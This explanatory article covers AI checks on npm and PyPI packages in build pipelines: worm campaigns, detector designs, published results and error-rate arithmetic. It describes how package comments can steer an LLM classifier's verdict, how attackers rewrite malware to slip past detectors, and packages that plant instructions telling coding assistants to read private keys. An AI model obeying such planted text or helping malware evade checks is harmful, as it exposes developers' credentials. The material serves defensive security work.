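# AI checks on software packages in build pipelines: how malicious packages get past them and how to guard the installation

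## How a package reaches a build, and where an AI check stands in the way

Programmers write only part of the code in a modern application. The rest comes in packages, which are reusable code that other people publish under a name and version number in a public registry. The registries that matter most here are npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). Anyone can open an account and publish there, including people who want to steal from whoever installs their package.

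Some software teams now use an AI check, in which a language model or another trained model reads third-party packages and classifies each as malicious or not. The gate is the rule that turns this verdict into a decision to install, hold or block the package. A malicious package can do harm during installation, before anyone uses it, so even an accurate check is of little use if it runs after installation.

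### From a proposed update to a finished build

A web application might, for example, have a library for handling dates as a dependency. When the library's maintainers publish a new version, Dependabot, the update bot of the code-hosting company GitHub, finds the release and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. This small change updates the version number in the file that lists the project's dependencies and adds a new entry to the lockfile, which records the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package the project installs. Since July 2026, the bot has by default waited until a release is three days old before opening a pull request, except for security fixes, according to GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*.

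The pull request starts the project's CI/CD pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases the software whenever its code changes. The work happens on a runner, the machine that executes pipeline jobs, in roughly this order:

1. The package manager works out what to install. The date library may need other packages, which need others again. These transitive dependencies come along although nobody on the project chose them.
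2. The package manager downloads everything from the registry and compares each file with the hash in the lockfile.
3. It runs the install scripts, which are pieces of code in a package that execute automatically on installation.
4. The pipeline builds the application and runs the tests. If somebody accepts the change, a later job releases the software.

The hash comparison does not protect against a malicious release. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash, but a bot that updates the project to a new version records the new file's hash even if the file is malicious.

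Runners often hold credentials, because a pipeline that releases software has to log in to a cloud account, a private code store or the registry itself. An install script has the same permissions as the job that started it, so it can read anything the job can. Tests run after installation, so by the time one fails, the script may already have sent the credentials away.

At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, to PyPI. A second followed at 21:08, and both were gone by 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz. Each version placed a startup file among the installed packages. Python processes such files whenever it starts, so the credential stealer ran even in projects that never loaded the framework, and a test suite written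 in Python would have launched it before the first test. The suite would probably still have passed, because both versions pulled in Microsoft's genuine core package and the framework worked as usual, according to *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026). Meanwhile, the stealer collected environment variables with words such as TOKEN or AWS in their names, read the environments of up to 300 other processes and tried to obtain fresh tokens from cloud services. Eric Paulsen, a field CTO at the software company Coder, told Help Net Security that the code has already run by the time anyone checks it.

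On the JavaScript side, npm has begun to close the most popular route, install scripts. Version 12 of its client runs a third-party package's install scripts only if the project has approved them, according to *npm v12's Biggest Security Change*, a post by the security company JFrog. This rule does not cover code that runs later, during the build or the tests. A package can also run code on installation without declaring a script. An npm worm of October 2026 did so through binding.gyp, a configuration file for compiling native modules, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*, which relays JFrog's research. JFrog lists that file among the things npm 12 blocks, but a check that looks only for declared install scripts would miss it.

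### How malicious packages arrive

The easiest way to get a malicious package into a build is to give it a lookalike name. The victim then has to mistype a name, misread one, or accept one that a coding assistant made up. In February 2026 the security company Socket disclosed a group of at least 19 malicious npm packages. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) lists them, with typical names such as claud-code, suport-color and yarsg. Their first stage stole credentials immediately, while a second, more thorough stage stayed dormant for 48 to 96 hours, which is longer than most trial runs in a sandbox.

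An attack through a compromised publisher doesn't depend on a mistake by the victim. The attacker takes over a maintainer's account, a publishing token or the project's release pipeline, and releases a new version of a package that many projects already use. Update bots then bring the new version to those projects. The agent-framework case looks like this kind of attack because the attacker managed to upload the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first, although Read had no confirmed root cause on the day. The package's reputation doesn't help detect such a release, because the name, download figures and history are genuine. Only the new code is malicious, so a check has to look at what changed since the last version.

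Other attackers publish a useful package and wait for people to adopt it. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes eight Python packages, including a mail parser, that worked as advertised and were released in four waves from late September 2026. Each wave split the harmful code between two packages from separate accounts, so scanning one package by itself could reveal at most part of the chain. The payload decrypted itself only where a certain other library was already loaded. No package had more than a few hundred downloads by mid-November. One of the earlier waves installed a trojan that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, but the latest packages carried only a harmless dummy payload. Island, the security firm that reported the findings, advises reviewing a new package together with its dependencies.

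Any of these packages can also enter as a transitive dependency. The pull request for the date library would then show a familiar name at the top and list the malicious package somewhere in the lockfile.

### The volume, and the Shai-Hulud worm

GitHub published 7,197 npm malware advisories in 2025, 69% more than in 2024, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Each advisory is a public notice that a package, or some version of it, is malicious. Only 2022 had more, at 7,433, when GitHub first loaded its historical records. ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection, found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Both counts leave out malicious packages that nobody detected.

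Part of the rise comes from Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that appeared on npm in September 2025. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the worm steals a token that permits publishing on npm, lists every package the token gives access to, inserts its own code into them and publishes the result as new versions. It then steals tokens from anyone who installs one of those versions. This makes a runner that publishes packages the worm's most valuable target, and one infected maintainer can spread it to the users of dozens of packages.

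Besides publishing rights, the October 2026 variant tried to steal GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI development tools from local files, pipeline environments and browser profiles, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's briefing *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Some variants monitor a stolen token and erase the victim's home directory if the owner revokes it.

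The waves so far, with the caveat that security companies did most of the counting:

- September and November 2025: the first wave reached more than 1,150 packages. The second reached 796 more and exposed about 14,000 secrets at 487 organisations, according to Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), in *CASHEWS*, a paper from Socket and the University of Wisconsin–Madison.
- April 2026: Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, dates new campaigns to the 22nd and the 29th. The later one is known as Mini Shai-Hulud.
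- May 2026: a wave on the 11th began in TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. On the 19th attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages within one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.
- June 2026: a variant with the name Miasma hit at least 32 packages in a Red Hat namespace on the 1st. By the 9th the headline count in SecurityWeek's *Shai Hulud* was over 100 packages across npm and PyPI, for Miasma and a sibling, Hades.
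- August 2026: ChainDrop started with the package keyv at 9:35 UTC on the 4th, and its last known malicious release came at 0:27 the next morning, according to GitGuardian (2026).
- September 2026: four packages appeared with the unchanged payload of 19 May.
- October 2026: a malicious release of the development kit for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, lasted about 11 minutes on the 8th before researchers spotted it.

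Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute most of GitHub's 7,197 advisories to Shai-Hulud, but their two counts add up to about 1,950 packages, or 27% of the total if each package received one advisory. For ChainDrop, Muncaster's (2026) *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* reports more than 400 packages, GitGuardian more than 800, and the security company Aikido more than 1,300, as relayed in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title measure how popular the affected packages normally are, not how many machines were infected.

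The change in how the worm gets in matters more to anyone who sets up a check. According to Akamai, every wave until the spring of 2026 began with a stolen credential. The TanStack wave began with a pull request from outside the project, which started a pipeline job that could write to the project's build cache. The attackers left their code in the cache. Eight hours later a maintainer merged an ordinary change, the project's release job loaded the poisoned cache, and the attackers' code took tokens from the runner's memory and exchanged them for the right to publish on npm. The resulting packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of which source code and which build process produced a package. ChainDrop arrived in a similar way. According to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*, the attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and changed the source code, and the project's own pipeline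 then built and published the poisoned versions.

The worm is also no longer limited to one group. TeamPCP, which claimed responsibility for the May wave, released the source code that month, and the first clones were in use by 18 May. Unit 42 notes that copycats have made it harder to tell who is behind a given wave.

### Four places for a check

An AI check can scan the registry's feed of new releases, filter downloads in a proxy, review the pull request, or work inside a coding agent.

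Scanning the feed means examining each new version once for all users, around the time it is published. Security companies do this from outside the registry, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues write that these companies increasingly rely on language models, often as the last in a series of tests. An outside scanner has to catch a malicious version before anyone installs it, and even the 11 minutes of the Tensorlake case are long enough for a busy pipeline to run. The registry can scan a version before users can install it, because it controls when the version becomes available. npm has done this since July 2026, and after the scan it publishes the version, holds it for manual review or blocks it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives the typical wait as about five minutes but does not name the scanning technique.

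The September packages still got through the registry's scan. Aikido, whose researcher reported them in ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, has a commercial interest in the registry's failures, and npm did not reply to ITPro before publication. Still, Aikido makes a simple claim, that the payload had the same hash as the one from May. A lookup in a list of known malware would therefore have found it without a model. A team that relies on the registry's scan does not know how often the scan is wrong.

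A proxy sits between the runner and the registry. The package manager requests every package from the proxy, which passes the file on only if the gate allows it. This is the strongest position for protecting a runner because the gate checks every package, including transitive dependencies, before any install script runs. The protection fails if the runner can bypass the proxy, either by reaching the registry directly or by installing a dependency from another web address. The proxy also doesn't control what an approved package downloads once it is running.

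In a pull request, the check can consider what the application does, which dependency changed, and whether a date library, for example, has a reason to read cloud credentials. The diff shows only a version number and some hashes, so the check has to fetch the package and examine its contents. Timing is a larger problem, because the pull request starts the pipeline at the same time as the check. Unless the installation waits for the result, the runner installs the package before the check has finished. A check that blocks only the merge keeps the malicious version out of the main branch but doesn't protect the runner.

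A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and executes commands on its own. It may install a package mid-task on a developer's machine, hours before any pull request exists, so a check that runs on the pull request comes too late to stop a malicious one. The check before installation is then either the agent's own judgement or a separate step that intercepts the install command. Attackers have also targeted the agents themselves. The February packages planted a fake tool server with instructions for coding assistants to read private keys, and the May worm hooked itself into the sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it remained after the package was removed.

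### Alarm or gate

In each of these places, a team can use the verdict as an alarm, which alerts somebody that a package looks malicious, or as a gate, which keeps the package from the runner until a verdict permits it.

Dependabot's malware alerts warn a team about malicious packages that its project already lists as dependencies. Once the team turns the alerts on, Dependabot compares the project's dependencies with the advisories in GitHub's database, which now cover eight package ecosystems, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. An advisory exists only after somebody has found the malware, and by then a runner may well have installed the package. The alert is still useful because the team learns which machines to rebuild and which credentials to replace.

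npm's publish-time scan is a gate, and so is a proxy that holds back a file. Gating makes greater demands on the check. A false alarm stops a build, where an alert would only have cost someone a few minutes, and a slow verdict delays every developer who waits for it. Even for alarms, GitHub took precautions against bad data: its import of outside malware reports publishes without human review, because hours matter, but a run that exceeds a set number of new advisories halts completely and publishes nothing. A gate also needs a rule for the package on which the check returns no verdict at all.

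The job log shows whether a pipeline's check can block an installation or only raise an alarm. Regardless of how the vendor describes the check, it can only raise an alarm if the install step can start before the verdict is returned.

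## How an AI check reads a package and reaches a verdict

In the simplest design that makes the install step wait for the verdict, a small program downloads the package, unpacks it without running any of it, and sends a language model a single request containing a fixed instruction followed by the package's source code. The model returns a score or a label. The program compares the answer with a threshold and exits with a success code or an error code, and the pipeline starts the install step only after a success code.

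### A single call to a model

Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for Socket, published the prompts of SocketAI, Socket's workflow for screening packages, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*. Its first stage is close to the simplest design, applied to one file at a time. The prompt tells the model to act as a JavaScript security analyst, defines malware, and gives examples such as data theft and reverse shells (connections through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine). It also tells the model not to report minified code, which developers compress to load faster.

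The file comes after the instruction. The model has to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. It fills in the code's purpose, where data comes from and goes, and what looks unusual, then gives a malware score between 0 and 1. If any file scores above 0.5, the whole package counts as malicious.

An automatic gate acts only on the score, which can contradict the written report. For one malicious package, GPT-4's report described code that collected sensitive user information and sent it to a remote location, but the score was 0.4. An analyst who read the report would probably have held the package, while the gate would have installed it. Zahan and colleagues also found answers that were hard to use because they had broken JSON, missing fields, or placeholder text copied from the template.

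The threshold is specific to a model and a prompt. *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested several thresholds with a small open model. Only 64% of the packages it flagged at 0.7 were malicious, compared with 96% at 0.8. The paper also reports that most scores lie near 0.1 or 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with such a large jump. In any case, a team that changes the model can't assume the old threshold still works.

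Nothing in this design reliably separates the check's instructions from the file it reads. A database can receive a command and its data separately, so it never executes the data, but a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Chat interfaces mark which text comes from the operator and which from the user, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority, but this is a learned tendency and the model can depart from it. SocketAI puts the package's code in the user's part, followed in the same message by a reminder of the task. A comment written by the package's author can therefore affect the verdict even though it does nothing when the code runs. The test data of Zahan and colleagues contained no attacks of this kind. They tried one real package with such a comment, and the models still flagged it, but one package is not enough to show that the check resists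 these attacks.

### Reading only what changed

A new release of an established package usually changes little, so a check can compare it with the previous release and send the model only the difference. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes a monitor of this kind, which he built on a Friday afternoon in March 2026 at Elastic, a company that sells security software. The monitor works like this:

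1. It polls the feeds in which PyPI and npm announce new releases.
2. It ignores everything outside a watchlist of the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
3. It downloads the old and the new version straight from the registry, without the package manager, so no code from the package ever runs.
4. It writes the differences into a report and passes that to a model through the coding tool Cursor, in read-only mode.
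5. The prompt lists warning signs, such as obfuscated code, unexpected network calls and abuse of install scripts, and asks for a line that reads either malicious or benign.
6. If the line reads malicious, the monitor posts an alert in Slack.

All of this ran on Desimone's laptop. He chose a fast, cheap model over the stronger ones he normally uses because the monitor had to process dozens of releases an hour.

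On the following Monday night, it flagged version 0.30.4 of axios, one of the most popular packages on npm. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions. These versions listed an extra dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose install script deployed the malware; axios itself contained none. The added entry was easier to notice in the diff than it would have been among the many harmless lines of the full package. The watchlist would probably not have covered plain-crypto-js itself.

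This account describes a single detection and comes from a vendor's employee. Desimone reports no false alarms over the first weekend, but he finds that odd and suspects he may have fitted the prompt too closely to the one compromised package he used to write it. He had also told the model to report only high-confidence cases, which reduces false alarms but can let less obvious attacks through. The monitor raised alerts but did not block installations. When Desimone contacted Elastic's security team, they were already dealing with a machine that had installed the malicious version.

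Comparing a release with the previous version is impossible when a package is new, so this method does not help with most packages that have lookalike names. It also misses malicious code that arrived in an earlier release, because that code no longer appears in the difference.

### Asking the model to check itself

SocketAI reads whole files and has the model review its own reports on them. In the first stage, the model writes several reports on the same file, five with GPT-3.5 or three with GPT-4. In the second, it receives the file and those reports, with instructions to look for errors, justify any risk score above 0.5 and challenge claims that rest on assumptions. In the third, it selects the best of the revised reports, improves it and sets the final score. Zahan and colleagues planned a fourth step, in which a human reads the result, but a team that connects the score directly to a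 gate removes that step.

Each file goes through the stages separately, so the model can't follow data from one file into another. The later rounds often produced reports that were nearly identical to the first ones and repeated their mistakes. For example, GPT-3.5 reviewed a readme file that held only placeholder text and concluded, after all its rounds, that the code was probably collecting system information.

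Self-criticism can even make the verdict worse. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SocketAI from the published prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model, and ran it on 6,420 malicious npm package versions. It missed 56% of them. According to Guo and colleagues, the critique stage led the model to downgrade correct detections. This test also had a limit of 20 files per package, which caused further misses, whereas Zahan and colleagues had evaluated every file. IntelGuard, also tested with GPT-4.1 mini, missed 6%. It retrieves similar pieces of known malware from a collection built on more than 8,000 threat reports and has the model compare the new code with them, without asking it to criticize its own answer.

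### Cutting the package down before the model reads it

Reading every file several times multiplies the cost, and some packages are enormous. The largest in Nguyen and colleagues' data had 15.8 million tokens. To shorten the input, they use program slicing, which keeps only the lines that lead to a sensitive operation.

A static analyser examines the package's code without running it. It looks first for sources, such as a command that reads environment variables, and then for sinks, such as a command that sends a web request or starts another program. If data can travel from a source to a sink, the lines along that path form a slice. The model scores each slice separately, and the highest score determines the verdict on the package.

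Slicing cut the average input from 162,920 tokens to 403 and the median from 3,594 to 228. A small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, could then run the check on two consumer graphics cards.

The drawback is that the model never receives code the slicer misses. Of 2,600 malicious packages, 44% produced no slice, mainly because they assembled their commands while running, which a static analyser can't follow. Nguyen and colleagues left those packages out of their test and recommend that a pipeline send such packages to a sandbox or a deobfuscation step. They had already excluded packages that contained only package.json, the file in which an npm package declares its dependencies and install scripts.

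### Letting an agent investigate

In the designs so far, the model sees only the text the program gives it, so it can only guess what an encrypted payload contains or what is at a web address. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system for PyPI that lets the model find out.

A supervising model reads the code, draws up a plan and hands tasks to two smaller models. One can decode or decrypt hidden text and run fragments of code in a sandbox for up to a minute. The other can search the web, fetch files from addresses in the code, and look up those addresses on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security vendors. The supervisor revises its plan after each result. In one example, a package contained an encoded Windows command. Decoding it revealed a Dropbox link. The VirusTotal lookup showed that seven vendors had flagged the link as malicious, and the supervisor then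 wrote its report.

CHASE reads only setup.py (which runs on installation), \_\_init\_\_.py (which runs when a program loads the package) and the Python files that \_\_init\_\_.py imports. Reading every file would have taken too much computing power. Toda and Mori cite earlier research in which 87.6% of malicious PyPI packages started their payload on installation or import, so CHASE may miss the other 12.4%. The median analysis took four and a half minutes on a data-centre graphics card, and some packages hit the 20-minute limit because the supervisor requested far too much detail, such as a vulnerability check of every dependency.

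The test may also have been easier than real use. The malicious packages came from a public collection of known malware, so outside services had had time to list their addresses. A newly published package has no such record.

### Matching patterns first

PyGuard uses the model's judgement only for unclear cases. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, which has the same lead author as the npm comparison, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four rule-based scanners over 18,137 PyPI packages and collected the code that the scanners flagged, rightly or wrongly. A language model translated each piece into a sequence of actions, such as "create a socket, connect, redirect input and output to it", which describes a reverse shell. An algorithm then searched for sequences that distinguish malicious from harmless code and reduced them to 304 patterns. Of these, 86 occurred only in malicious code, 192 only in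 harmless code, and 26 in both.

To check a new package, PyGuard translates each file that contains sensitive operations into actions in the same way. If a file matches a malicious-only pattern, PyGuard immediately flags it as malicious. If it matches only a mixed pattern, or nothing, the model decides whether it is malicious after receiving the code and the most similar harmless and malicious examples. Most of the saving comes from files that skip this last step.

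The pattern stage still depends on a model to translate the code. Experts reviewed 500 translated snippets and found 92% fully correct. In most of the errors, the translation included an action that the code did not perform. PyGuard reads only Python code inside the package. It missed 19 malicious packages in the main test: 8 relied on a malicious dependency, 6 installed code from remote repositories at run time, and 5 kept the payload in files of another type.

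### The reported results

These are the results that the developers report for their own systems. Elastic's monitor is absent because nobody has published a test of it.

| System | Test packages | Malicious packages missed | False alarms | Time or cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocketAI with GPT-4 | 5,115 from npm, 2,180 of them malicious | 90 | 3 | about $0.39 at the time |
| Slicing with DeepSeek-Coder | 2,537 from npm that yielded a slice, 1,453 of them malicious | about 390 | about 40 | no fee, two consumer graphics cards |
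| CHASE | 3,000 from PyPI, 500 of them malicious | 0, but 8 timed out | 2, and 25 timed out | 4.5 minutes (median), own hardware |
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 4,757 from PyPI, 2,363 of them malicious | 19 | 2 | 34 seconds, $0.023 |

The rows cannot be read as a ranking because the packages, registries and models all differ. SocketAI's miss rate, for example, was about 4% in its developers' own test, 56% in the npm comparison, and about 12% when the PyGuard team ran it on PyPI packages with GPT-4.1 and a smaller model.

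If a pipeline treated an empty slice as clean, the slicing check would catch about 41% of all 2,600 malicious packages, compared with 73% of the 1,453 left after the paper's exclusions. The paper also reports a headline accuracy of 87%, but its other figures give about 83%.

PyGuard raised 2 false alarms, while GuardDog, a widely used rule-based scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, raised 141 on the same packages. PyGuard's abstract gives a range of 1,927 to 2,117 for false alarms "in existing tools", but that range covers only the worst performers. Guo and colleagues also report that PyGuard found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI between March and June 2024, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed. GPT-4.1, the model in the table, did not exist then, so that deployment must have used a different model.

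### What a model adds to rules and sandboxes

A rule-based scanner searches the code for fixed patterns. It is fast, cheap to run, and does well on ordinary malware. In the npm comparison, GuardDog took 2.6 seconds per package, compared with 146 seconds for the rebuilt SocketAI. It missed 10% of the malicious packages and raised about 180 false alarms on 7,288 harmless ones. Only IntelGuard did better overall among the compared tools that rely on a language model for the verdict. GuardDog did well partly because 80% of the malicious packages, which date from 2025 or earlier, contained undisguised code.

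Rules struggle to tell malicious code from harmless code because both use the same functions. The function that starts a build script can also start a reverse shell. Packj, a scanner that flags every use of a sensitive function, missed barely 1% of the malware but flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GuardDog has stricter rules, such as looking for data that flows from a sensitive place to the network, so it caught only 7% of the packages that build and execute code at run time.

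A sandbox runs the package on an isolated machine and records what it does, so obfuscation matters less. Someone still has to decide whether the recorded behaviour is harmful. Packj's sandbox mode missed under 5% of the malware but flagged 4,656 harmless packages. A sandbox also records only what happens during the test, so it can miss payloads that stay dormant or encrypted, as those of the February and DevGating packages did.

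A model can take the code's purpose into account. Guo and colleagues describe two Python packages that encode data and make web requests with nearly the same functions. One fetches an image from a server on the user's own machine, and the other sends the system's list of user accounts to an outside address. Three rule-based scanners, including GuardDog, flagged the harmless one. The packages differ in which data they read and where they send it, and a model can recognize this from the code without a rule written for it.

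It is uncertain how well models detect malicious packages. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found that they recognised familiar code patterns but missed malice that depended on context or the author's intent. The models' scores for telling malicious from harmless packages ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but each configuration was tested on only 10 malicious files, so a single file could shift a score noticeably. The researchers recommend using models for a first sorting, with a human reviewing what they flag.

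SocketAI, for example, missed a package that contained code to sabotage another package by preventing its download from finishing. GPT-4 described the malicious package as a utility for loading modules and scored it 0. The code didn't steal data or contact a strange server, and a reader had to know which package it targeted to recognise the harm.

Results on obfuscated code are mixed too. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 about 2,000 packages that they had obfuscated with an automatic tool, it missed only 13 of the malicious ones but flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless ones. It seems to have treated the obfuscation itself as evidence of malice. With PyGuard's patterns and examples, false alarms fell to 25. This reduction matters a great deal for a gate, because some legitimate publishers obfuscate their code to protect it.

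### What a team has to decide

For an update to a package already in use, the changes since the previous version are a better starting point than the whole package, as long as the model can also open the surrounding files. A package that is new to the project needs a complete reading, including any dependency that an update adds, however minor it looks. In the axios attack, the install script was in the added dependency, so a check that read only the axios code would have found nothing wrong.

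Calling the model more than once is worth paying for if the further calls bring in something new, such as a decrypted payload or a comparable piece of malware. The npm comparison suggests that asking the same model to reconsider the same file gains little and may do harm. A team can also save money by running a cheap scanner first and sending the model only the files it flags. For SocketAI, this cut the number of files from 18,754 to 4,146 and the GPT-4 bill from $2,014 to $482. However, the whole check then misses any malicious file the scanner misses, because the model never receives it. Slow designs are more practical if the team stores each verdict under the package's hash, so that each version is analyzed only once, however many builds install it.

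On npm, a check should read package.json as well as the JavaScript files, because packages declare their install scripts there. In the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, 82% of the malicious versions declared an install script. The check also needs the list of dependencies and some idea of what the package is supposed to do.

The publisher writes a package's description and readme, so an attacker can make them match the code. Release dates and changes to account details come from the registry's own records, so they are harder to fake. The axios attackers, for example, replaced the maintainer's email address with their own before they published. For an update, the description from an older, trusted version is a safer guide to the package's purpose than the new one.

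## Measuring how often the check is wrong

SocketAI missed a far larger share of malicious packages in the test by Guo and colleagues than in its developers' own test. A team that wants to use AI to check packages before they reach its runners therefore needs error rates for its own model, prompt and packages. It also needs to know how to interpret published error rates.

### The rates and what they depend on

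The miss rate is the share of malicious packages that a check marks as clean. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless packages that it marks as malicious. Instead of the miss rate, research papers usually report recall, which is the share of malicious packages that the check catches. A recall of 80% therefore means a miss rate of 20%. Papers also report precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

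Precision depends on how common malicious packages are in the test. Many academic test sets contain about as many malicious packages as harmless ones, while a project's real updates contain almost none. This difference also affects F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1. A check with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.88 on a test set that is half malicious, but only 0.016 if one package in 10,000 is malicious.

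### What an alarm or an approval tells the team

Nobody knows how many of the updates that reach a typical project are malicious, so one in 10,000 is only an assumption. With the error rates above, a million updates would divide like this:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 80 | 9,999 |
| Check approves | 20 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The check correctly passes 99% of harmless packages, but it still raises about 125 false alarms for each true one. Even so, an alarm raises the odds that a package is malicious 80-fold, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 125. The workload may be bearable, since a team that takes in 10,000 updates a year would investigate about 100 false alarms, or two a week.

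An approval carries much less information. Before the check, there is one malicious update for every 9,999 harmless ones. Among the approved updates there is one for about every 49,500, so an approval lowers the odds of malice by a factor of five. The general rule is:

odds after approval = odds before × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here the factor is 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or 4.95. Because the false-alarm rate is small, the value of an approval depends almost entirely on the miss rate. If an attacker raises the miss rate to 47%, for instance with text that misleads the model, the factor falls to 0.99 ÷ 0.47, or about 2.1.

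The rule also applies to a package the team already has reason to distrust. If the team estimates a 10% chance that the package is malicious, perhaps because an unknown account has just taken over the project, an approval from this check lowers that to about 2%. That is still more than 200 times the assumed rate for ordinary updates.

### The 2026 test of 13 models

Ryan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with 12 open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model read a file from a PyPI package and classified the package as malicious or not. The researchers used five kinds of prompt, from a plain question to prompts with worked examples or several lines of reasoning. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They tested 190 combinations of model, prompt and temperature.

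Averaged over each model's settings, GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 at 0.99, followed by Llama 3.3 at 0.70. The weakest model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, had 0.40. Overall, the prompt affected the score far more than the temperature did. The plain question averaged 0.74, while the prompt with worked examples averaged only 0.23. Temperature could still matter for single models. With the same prompt, Qwen3 Coder scored 0 at one temperature and 1 at another. A published score is of little use to a team that doesn't also copy the prompt and settings.

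Most of the errors were false alarms. In 51% of the combinations, more than half of the alarms were wrong, while only 1.6% missed more than half of the malicious files. The sample had about nine harmless files for every malicious one. If a model flagged all the malicious files and 10 of the 93 harmless ones, half of its alarms would be wrong. If one update in 10,000 were malicious, the same model would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

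In another task, the models had to identify what made each of 370 packages malicious, choosing from a list of 47 indicators such as shell commands, data theft or a name that imitates a popular package. The average F1, weighted by how often each indicator occurs, was 0.48, and the models missed 59% of the indicators that were present. They were fairly good at recognising shell commands but missed 97% of the package names that combined a well-known name with another word, since the code contains no list of popular packages to compare them with. Only 135 of 50,892 usable answers named exactly the right indicators. Another 22,258 answers, 30% of the total, were unusable because of timeouts, formatting problems or other errors.

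The model's verdict can be right even when its explanation is wrong. Anyone investigating an alarm should read the code and treat the explanation as a list of places to look.

Ryan and colleagues found that models rarely miss a malicious package, so they advise using models for initial screening and having people review every alarm. They also advise teams to choose small, cheap models, because size had no statistically significant effect on how well the models named indicators. But that test included only 12 models of known size, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and GPT-4.1 was far ahead of the rest in the detection task.

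### Why ten malicious files are too few

The finding that models rarely miss malware is based on little data. Ryan and colleagues collected 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages, but to save computing costs they used only 2.5% of them for the detection task. This left 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, with one file from each. The models' 19,570 answers were all about these 103 files.

A model that catches all ten malicious files in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26% (the one-sided 95% bound), or about one malicious package in four. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of catching all ten is (1 − *m*)<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 5% when *m* reaches 26%. By the same calculation, a model that raises no alarm on 93 harmless files could still have a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, that rate would produce over 300 false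 alarms for each true one.

The best results are also somewhat inflated. Nine of the 13 models scored above 0.90 in their best setting, but the researchers chose that setting using the same files that produced the score.

All the harmless packages in the test were short. The researchers started with 9,127, half of them longer than 288 lines, and kept the 3,700 shortest that had at least 20 lines, the longest of which had 260. They wanted to match the malicious packages, whose median length was 36 lines, and to fit the models' context windows. So the test doesn't measure false alarms on large, ordinary libraries. Length probably matters, because in the indicator task the average score fell from nearly 0.5 to 0.38 once a package had more than 34 lines.

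The results also raise two smaller doubts. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen the packages in training, because the packages were public. The paper also gives 0.14 as the F1 score of a model that flags every file, but with 10 malicious files out of 103 it would be 0.18, so some of the scores may not come from exactly the sample the paper describes.

The advice to have a person confirm every alarm is sound, since false alarms were common even in this easy test. But a person who reviews only the alarms won't see the malicious packages that the model missed, and ten files are too few to estimate how many there are.

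### What happens when attackers adapt

Tests with known malware also leave out attackers who rewrite their code until a check approves it. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) measured how much such rewriting affects a detector of Python malware. Some of them work for SAP, and one works for the security vendor Endor Labs. Their detector is XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, and it judges a package by several hundred measurements, such as how often the code calls sensitive functions. The exact figures therefore don't carry over to language models.

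The researchers trained and tested the detector on MalwareBench, a public collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. They then used a program to rewrite the malicious test samples without changing what they did. The program disguised text and function calls, renamed things and added useless code, using the detector's score to find the changes that made a sample look most harmless. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 95% of the ordinary samples and 24% of the altered ones. An approval therefore lowered the odds that a package was malicious 21-fold with the ordinary samples, but only 1.3-fold with the altered ones.

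Adversarial training is the usual remedy. The researchers added altered samples to the training data, retrained the detector and ran the attack program against it again. The retrained detector caught 87% of the altered samples, up from 24%. The new attacks used the same kinds of alteration as the training samples, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a new technique.

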